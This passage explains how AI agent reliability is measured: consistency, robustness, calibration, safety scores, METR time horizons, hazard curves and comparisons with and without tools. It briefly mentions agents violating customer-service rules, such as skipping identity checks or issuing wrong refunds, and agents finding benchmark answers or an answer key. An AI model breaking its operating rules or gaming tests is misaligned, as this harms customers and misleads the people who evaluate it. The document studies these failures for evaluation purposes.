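Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The third metric, the Brier score, depends on both. With c for the confidence and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is:

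Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

(In statistics the name usually refers to the average itself, where lower is better.)

Two imaginary agents that each succeed 70% of the time show why calibration is not enough. The first states 70% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.79. The second states 90% when it has succeeded and 60% when it has failed. Its calibration is only 0.75, but its discrimination is 1 and its Brier score is 0.885. A manager could catch all of the second agent's failures by checking every report marked 60%, but could not use the first agent's stated confidence to decide what to check.

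According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, only the Brier score counts towards the predictability dimension, because it already reflects the other two measures. But it also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a Brier score equal to its success rate.

### Safety and the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for whether an agent keeps to its rules and how much harm follows if it does not. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for violations. In customer service, for example, the agent must verify the caller's identity, refund the right amount and make no changes the customer has not requested. Skipping the identity check counts as a violation even if the caller turns out to be the account holder, because an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. Compliance is the share of runs without any violation. The harm score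 is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each of the other runs, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Together they give:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

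The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because good results on the other measures could hide a rare catastrophe. In *New Paper*, an essay on their preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason, which is that they are still revising how they measure safety. The safety score can also hide catastrophes because it is an average. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs or a low-severity violation in 4%. A company whose agent can delete records should therefore look at compliance and severity separately.

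### Fifteen models on two tests

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code and read files. Its answers are short, and a program can check them. For τ-bench, they used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They used one scaffold for each test and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

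The design specifies five runs of each task, tool faults with a probability of 0.2 per call, and format changes of medium intensity. But the published τ-bench figures fit three runs of each task better than five. With 26 tasks, three runs each make 78 runs and five make 130. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. In a total of 78, one run changes the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between agents on τ-bench mean little.

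The table shows the lowest and highest GAIA scores of the 15 agents, from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test, alongside GPT-5.5's scores. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly. The scores date from after the team closed several ways for agents to find the answers.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
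| Trajectory, types of action | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Trajectory, order of actions | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Resource consistency | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

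Outcome consistency is low for agents that people might want to leave unattended. After correction for the use of five runs, it ranges from roughly 0.48 to 0.80, which means that two runs at the same question have the same outcome between 74% and 90% of the time. For GPT-5.5, they have the same outcome 75% of the time.

The agent with the lowest success rate, 12.9%, shares the top outcome consistency of 0.84 with three agents that are right on 68% to 79% of the questions. Results on τ-bench are similar. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the small model from early 2024 succeeded in 20.5% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.76. The much more capable model in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* succeeded in 60.3% of runs and scored 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because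 they have more ways to solve a problem. They also mention, when discussing hard questions, that weak agents fail consistently. This explains some of the similarity, and consistency of this kind is of little use.

Most agents coped well with broken tools. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 had a fault robustness of at least 0.95. But the test was gentler than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests, because in the paper's pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail 10.5% of the time, and the agent sees an error in about 2% of calls. In a run with 20 calls, it has a 35% chance of seeing at least one error. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their format changes also cover only a small part of the changes in real systems, where whole databases and interfaces change.

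Rewording the request hurt performance more. Prompt robustness on GAIA fell as low as 0.66, and even the agent with the highest success rate, 79.2%, lost 12% of its successes. GPT-5.5 lost 9% of its successes on GAIA but none on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks: an airline agent has only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, while an agent searching the open web may follow a different line of search and never correct it. If they are right, a company that tests its agent on a few standard procedures will underestimate how much wording matters in research.

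Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate (calibration) than at spotting their own failures (discrimination). The best calibration on GAIA was 0.97, but no agent's discrimination exceeded 0.80. The agent with the highest success rate had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, which is not far above guessing. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 had a calibration of 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.57. Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination was 0.41, so it tended to be more confident when it had failed than when it had succeeded. A company that plans to have people review only low-confidence cases should first measure discrimination on its own tasks.

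Agents committed almost no violations on GAIA. On τ-bench, the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. The average severity of the worst violation in those runs differed much less, at 0.7 and 0.6, although the GPT-5.5 average is based on about five runs. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but Claude 3 Haiku's average of 0.7 is possible only if the judge rated a violation as high in at least 40% of its runs with violations.

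### Objections to the framework

Measuring reliability separately could become unnecessary if models were capable enough, since a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable. In the essay, Rabanser and colleagues think that for autonomous work where mistakes are costly, accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that.

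The objection has more support than this reply suggests, because by their own formulas an agent with 99% accuracy has an outcome consistency of at least 0.96 and gets a Brier score of 0.99 by always claiming certainty. But high accuracy in normal conditions doesn't guarantee discrimination or robustness. The same agent might fail half the time when customers phrase their requests differently. The case for separate measurement is therefore strongest for robustness, discrimination and the severity of failures, and weakest for outcome consistency in an agent that rarely fails.

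A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well and be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that their metrics describe behaviour and that users should leave out or reweight any that do not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it means no single ranking is right for everyone. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its GAIA scores as 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, an average of 0.79. Another agent, with a success rate of 54.7%, has 0.78, 0.73 and 0.94, an average of 0.82. If a user leaves out consistency, GPT-5.5 moves ahead, with an average of 0.875 against 0.835.

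The default weights count the three dimensions equally, but predictability consists of the Brier score alone, while consistency has three equally weighted parts: outcomes, trajectories and resources. The Brier score, which rates the agent's confidence in its own work, therefore makes up a third of the overall score, and outcome consistency a ninth. An agent that raised its outcome consistency from 0.60 to 1 would gain only 0.04 overall. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, criticises the lack of guidance on choosing weights, since a bank would care far more about harm than about variable costs. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics overlap and asks for an analysis of their correlations. Rabanser and colleagues concede that the choices are subjective, but say in the essay that they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments, so they could not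 have picked the ones that made progress look slow. This addresses the suspicion of bias but does not show that the weights suit any particular user, who would do better to read the separate scores.

The objection that the range of tests is narrow is harder to answer. Two tests cover few of the things people use agents for, and the PREreview reviewer notes that medicine, law and finance are missing. Each test used only one scaffold, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. They plan to try commercial ones such as Claude Code. They also warn that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that some need for their best accuracy.

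In an audit before the final results, the team discovered that its GAIA scaffold had failed on every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. A fault like that lowers the success rate but raises outcome consistency, since the agent fails those tasks every time. Comparisons between models therefore depend on the quality of the scaffold they share.

### Comparing how agents work

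Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with identical requests and robustness with changed ones. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) combine the two. They run an agent on a task and on altered versions with the same meaning, then calculate the share of all pairs of runs in which both succeed or both fail. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability scores 0.5. If the alterations make no difference, a score of A corresponds to 2A − 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' scale.

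Raj and colleagues tested two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the open scaffold OpenHands. They ran each prompt three times, on tasks comprising 500 software issues, 64 data-transformation jobs and 500 function-calling exercises. When they reworded the instructions, agreement was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90, or 0.50 to 0.80 on the other scale. Agreement fell further when they changed the working environment.

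In the worst case, the function-calling exercises asked for XML instead of JSON (two common ways of writing structured data), and the success rate of the Kimi-K2 agent dropped to 0.1%. The agent chose suitable functions but wrote XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, and the same calls worked in JSON. Its agreement score was only 0.345, even though it failed almost every time with XML, because the disagreement came from pairs of one original run and one altered run. On the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues, the XML runs alone would have an outcome consistency near 1, and environment robustness would be close to zero. Measuring the two separately makes it easier to see that the agent fails consistently because it cannot write correct XML.

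Raj and colleagues also generalise the trajectory metrics. An average similarity of 0.6 between runs might be normal for an agent or might be the effect of an altered request, and the average alone cannot distinguish the two. They therefore compare three averages:

shift = similarity between original runs + similarity between altered runs − 2 × similarity between original and altered runs

If the alteration has no effect, all three similarities are the same on average and the shift is zero. If it changes the agent's route, original and altered runs resemble each other less than runs of the same kind do, and the shift is positive. Statisticians call the shift the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity measure must meet certain mathematical conditions, which the edit count used by Rabanser and colleagues may not satisfy. Raj and colleagues therefore replace the edit count with a measure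 that considers every way of lining up two sequences, instead of only the one that needs the fewest edits.

In one experiment, the agents had to fetch a description of each software issue from a mock issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. The Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to 25%. Its runs still used similar types of action (0.93) but in quite different orders (0.55), and the GPT-5-mini agent showed the same pattern (0.97 and 0.58). Raj and colleagues conclude that the agents pick the right tools but struggle to use them in the right order. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from GAIA and interpret it as a weakness in planning. However, the gap is partly due to how the two metrics are calculated. In the sales example, swapping two of the four actions lost no points on the first scale and half the points on the second, although both orders worked. To show poor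 planning, a study would have to find that runs with unusual orders fail more often.

Raj and colleagues examine when two runs diverge. Differences near the start may be harmless exploration, while differences near the end can mean that the agent has not settled on what to deliver. They recalculate the order score with heavier weights on later actions, so the score rises if the runs differ mainly early on. On data-transformation jobs with reordered column headings, the GPT-5-mini agent's score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 because its runs differed mainly in the first quarter. The Kimi-K2 agent's score fell from 0.43 to 0.38, with differences centred around the middle of its runs. They recommend steadier initial planning for coding agents and a final check of the results for data agents, but tested neither remedy.

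Their formal test of consistency is less informative than the scores because it checks only whether an agent is perfectly consistent, so a single disagreement between two runs fails it. The trajectory scores depend on what counts as the same action. Two calls to the same tool count as identical even if the agent filled in an optional setting in only one of them, and Raj and colleagues found that runs could diverge in exactly these details. For the sales agent, two database queries would count as the same action even if one of them covered the wrong year.

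## How does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and it is often harder in other ways too. An agent that can total one month's invoices correctly nearly every time may fail at an analysis that would take a person two days. METR summarizes this relation with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. METR's data support a rough estimate for 80%, but an estimate for 99% depends mostly on which curve the analyst assumes.

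### How METR estimates a horizon

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), measures tasks by how long they take skilled professionals. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable timings, an expert estimates the length.

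The agent then attempts each task about six times, and software marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%, so the curve crosses 50% where t equals h. The fitting software finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives a task less weight if the task belongs to a large family of similar ones.

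METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires tasks ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 2 hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires tasks 7.7 doublings shorter than 10 hours, so its 99% horizon is about 3 minutes.

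METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Estimates of a strong agent's horizon are imprecise partly because few tasks lie near it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from 2025, points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve smoothed over this sharp drop and put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although the model did better than 50% on somewhat longer tasks. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same growth in horizons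 over the years, which supports the trend but does not make any one model's horizon more precise.

### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 10-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only given the earlier fixes.

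An agent fails some tasks below its time horizon, and its odds are not even on every task near the horizon. GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might finish it much sooner.

Horizons also differ by type of work. METR estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The sales manager therefore cannot assume that a 10-hour horizon on software tasks applies to reports.

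### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task for an agent that has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, success decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is a half-life:

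p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at half of 10-hour tasks, so it has a 93.3% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work (0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the agent succeeds at 25% of 20-hour tasks. Every further 10 hours halves its chances, to 12.5% for 30-hour tasks.

The horizon for another success rate p is h multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. For 80%, this factor is 0.322, which gives 3.2 hours, while the logistic curve gave 2 hours and 3 minutes for an agent with the same 50% horizon. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145, which gives about 9 minutes.

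Ord explains the curve by suggesting that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. If this is right, agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, since an agent that repaired an error would not fail the task. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which gives 0.4%, so the gap between people's results and the prediction is wider than he suggests. Some of this gap may come from pooling people of different ability, as Ord acknowledges, because the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

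### Which curve fits better?

Ord judged by eye that the constant hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. However, it somewhat overestimates success on shorter tasks. The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), and Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly a fifth across models.

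By February 2026 Ord had changed position. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts the results of a reanalysis that used the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the constant-hazard formula:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

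| | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 23% | 20% |

Across the curves, the 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. The 99% horizons of the logistic and Weibull curves differ sixfold here, but Ord reports a twentyfold difference when those curves are fitted to METR's data.

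In a March 2026 note, METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of tasks for each model, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and METR's usual logistic curve, which has a separate slope for each model, predicted almost as well. METR did not test a constant hazard, but the Weibull estimates are evidence against one for these tasks.

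A constant hazard fits other tasks better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. They measured difficulty by the five fastest human solving times. For each of 22 model configurations, they sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and fitted a constant hazard to the average success rates. The median R², the share of variation explained by the fitted curve, was 0.92. R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4, the best-covered model, but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4's half-life of 4.1 hours was close to the 50% horizon of 4.3 hours from a logistic fit.

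Six data points provide only a weak test. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group in which a model never succeeded, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This removes the hardest problems, where the curves differ a lot. They add that solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on one mathematical insight. A good fit there is therefore weak evidence for Ord's explanation, which requires a long series of steps.

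*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of generated tasks over 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, the step-by-step version of a constant hazard, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the others, success stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. The paper compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, so the result does not show that it would fit better than a logistic or Weibull curve. How steeply success fell depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model, so a slope measured on one type of task may not apply to another.

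### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

All of these curves describe the middle of the range reasonably well because most of the informative results are there, but the 99% horizon lies far from the middle. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise. If an agent failed three of 300 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 97.1% to 99.7%. If each band covered one doubling of length, the range from 15 seconds to 32 minutes would need seven bands and 2,100 tasks. METR's current set has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to about 30 hours.

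The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, so that even a perfect agent failed them, no agent could score above 98% at any length, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The same faulty tasks would hardly affect the 50% horizon. The tasks would need to be varied too, because a narrow set could easily miss the one kind of request that the agent fails in real use. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long humans take on them.

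Published 80% horizons also contain less independent information than they appear to, because METR calculates them from the same two parameters, h and β, instead of measuring them separately. If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and equally well on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at anything.

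### How far the published horizons depend on modelling

The March note describes a similar effect at the other end of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, but the logistic curve predicts close to 100% success on very short tasks. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

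METR changed its data for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on its measure, so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to recent models' results lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

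The choice of tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve. When METR removed the tasks whose contents are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. Errors in the human timings also add uncertainty, but METR still considers task selection the biggest source. Most of the alternative estimates stayed within METR's published intervals.

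Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten, because its curve ignores how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. The objection depends on what the curve represents. If it describes a task of typical difficulty, a user who faces a mixture of easy and hard tasks will see more failures than it predicts. But METR fits the curve to results from all the tasks, so it can also be read as the average success rate at each length, which already includes the variation.

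Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, take this second view and also question a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the agents, and fitted it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with length up to about two minutes and again beyond about 30 minutes. It barely rose in between, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a five-minute one.

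A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flexible curve predicted results held back from the fitting better than a logistic curve did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide.

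The flat stretch still matters for strong agents at high success rates. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes with a constant hazard and 3 minutes with the logistic curve, both within the stretch. If task length has little effect on difficulty there, a tiny change in the success rate could move the 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. A company might then gain very little reliability by giving an agent 5-minute jobs instead of 25-minute ones. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, though, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that other flat stretches could appear as testers add longer tasks.

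### Does the risk of failure change during a run?

Ord's revised view is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. The curves cannot establish this, because they compare different tasks rather than following a single run. For example, an agent might face two equally common kinds of task, and its chance of getting through each hour's worth of work might always be 90% on the easy kind and 30% on the hard kind. It would succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. Its apparent chance of failing would therefore be 40% in the first hour, 25% in the second and 16% in the third. This apparent chance falls only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on the easy kind.

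Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 article. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is a general problem. A mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any logistic horizon curve with a slope of at most 0.69 per doubling, and METR's average slope is 0.6. The same curve is also compatible with hazards that rise within every task. METR's tasks clearly vary in difficulty at a given length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a run's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous successes or failures, compared with the 83% that actually were.

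Repeated runs can help distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's current data, both runs of a one-hour task succeeded about as often as one run of a 1.6-hour task, taking the median of 20 models. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task. For nine of the ten strongest models, the 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard, but it did so for none of them when Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times.

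This analysis also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic. The model starts with a given number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with each following pair. Every step uses the previous result, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 100 chains of each length, eight times each.

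The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Being part of a longer task made the same steps harder. In a repeat with the developer's recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short chains and 13.4% in the long ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get its first 48 steps right when the chain had 96 steps.

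Zhao then tested the effects of longer lists of numbers in the prompt and of more steps separately. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists caused most of the loss in accuracy, although they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps with the same lists made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy.

Errors also became more frequent as the long runs went on. If the risk of error had been the same in both halves of a chain, the share of fully correct runs would have been the square of the share that reached the midpoint without a mistake. The actual share was about 50 percentage points lower than that for Qwen3-8B on 48-step chains, and 13 points lower for gpt-oss-20b on 96-step chains. Each comparison uses chains of a single length, so it does not depend on the assumption that had just failed.

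Zhao's tests were arithmetic exercises answered in text, without tools. An agent working on real software can run a test, see an error and correct it, and Zhao's results do not show how much this offsets the growing risk. They are evidence against treating a falling hazard as a general property of language models. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short chains. Splitting a long job into shorter ones may therefore make an agent more reliable, provided that someone checks each intermediate result before the next part begins.

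## How does the estimate change when the same model is given tools?

Zhao's models worked out their sums in text and made more errors as the chains grew longer. With a tool that runs code, they could have written a short program to do all 48 steps. A tool can therefore greatly raise a success rate without any change to the model. But tools can also break, destroy files or lead an agent to the answer key, so a higher score does not always mean more reliable work.

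### Designing the comparison

Testers can isolate the effect of tools by giving one model the same questions with and without them and grading all the answers the same way. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly in chat and 150 with a search tool. The gain of 15 percentage points could come from 30 newly correct answers and no new errors, or from 40 newly correct answers and ten new errors. In the second case, searching led the model to wrong answers on ten questions it had answered correctly from memory, perhaps because it relied on an inaccurate page. A company whose questions resemble those ten would be better off without the tool, but could not tell this from the two success rates alone.

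With b questions gained and c lost out of n, the standard error of the gain is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the model gains 40 correct answers with the tool and loses ten, the standard error of the net gain is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. Some of the losses may be due to chance. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode will succeed in chat and fail with the tool in 16% of paired runs. Testers therefore need several runs per question in each mode to find the questions on which the tool lowers accuracy.

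Changing only the tools is hard. An agent that searches also reasons about the results, so it produces many more tokens, and extra reasoning can improve answers even without tools. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* collects published scores on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that test factual recall. It lists 55.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 46.0% without it, apparently with no browsing in either case. A tester who compared a quick chat answer with a long search run might credit the search tool with a gain that came from reasoning.

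Testers can give the model the same token budget with and without tools. This isolates the effect of the tool but can handicap the agent, because search results use up tokens too. Testers can also run each mode at its normal settings, which shows what a customer would gain by switching. Differences in prompts and scaffolds can also affect the comparison. An agent's instructions often include advice on planning and checking as well as descriptions of its tools, so the chat prompt should include that advice too.

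Developers' headline scores seldom meet these conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does. Choosing the best of several settings raises the reported score even if the settings are equally good. If five settings have the same true success rate and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that developers can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing".

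### Factual errors with and without browsing

Some developers report error rates with and without browsing in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another model, with web access, checked the responses for factual errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

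*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary on the launch, repeats hallucination rates for three models and adds that browsing lowered the rate for GPT-5.2. Aigazine gives lower rates of responses with a major error. These rates are probably with browsing, although Aigazine does not state whether the models could browse. In the table, we assume that they are, and that both sources use the same measure.

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing (probable) |
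|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

On this reading, browsing removed nearly half of GPT-5.2's faulty responses, more than half of GPT-5's and less than a third of GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 gave fewer faulty responses than GPT-5 without browsing but more with it. A difference of one or two points may be due to chance, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on a par with its predecessors or slightly better. Still, the most accurate model in chat may not be the most accurate with search.

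The error rate depends heavily on whether it counts claims or responses. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. If each claim in a response has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 15% chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI also reports an error rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. A rate that low is probably a share of claims rather than responses.

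The grading may favour browsing slightly. A grader with web access can find the same mistaken page the agent relied on, and would then accept the mistake. An answer could also be right but cite a page that does not support it, and a count of factual errors would not include that problem.

The benefit of browsing depends heavily on the questions. Browsing lowered GPT-5.2's rate by about five points on ordinary prompts, many of which a model can answer from memory. The gain seems much larger on SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* lists scores of 49.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and notes that scores above 90% usually indicate browsing or other tools. This is weaker evidence than comparing the same model with and without tools, because the scores above 90% may come from other models.

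Without tools, a model can also reduce its errors by declining to answer. On a revised version of SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, so it answered 19% of all the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly. A model that answered everything and got half right would have a much higher success rate but about three times as many wrong answers. Comparisons between modes should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, since search may turn abstentions into correct answers without removing any errors.

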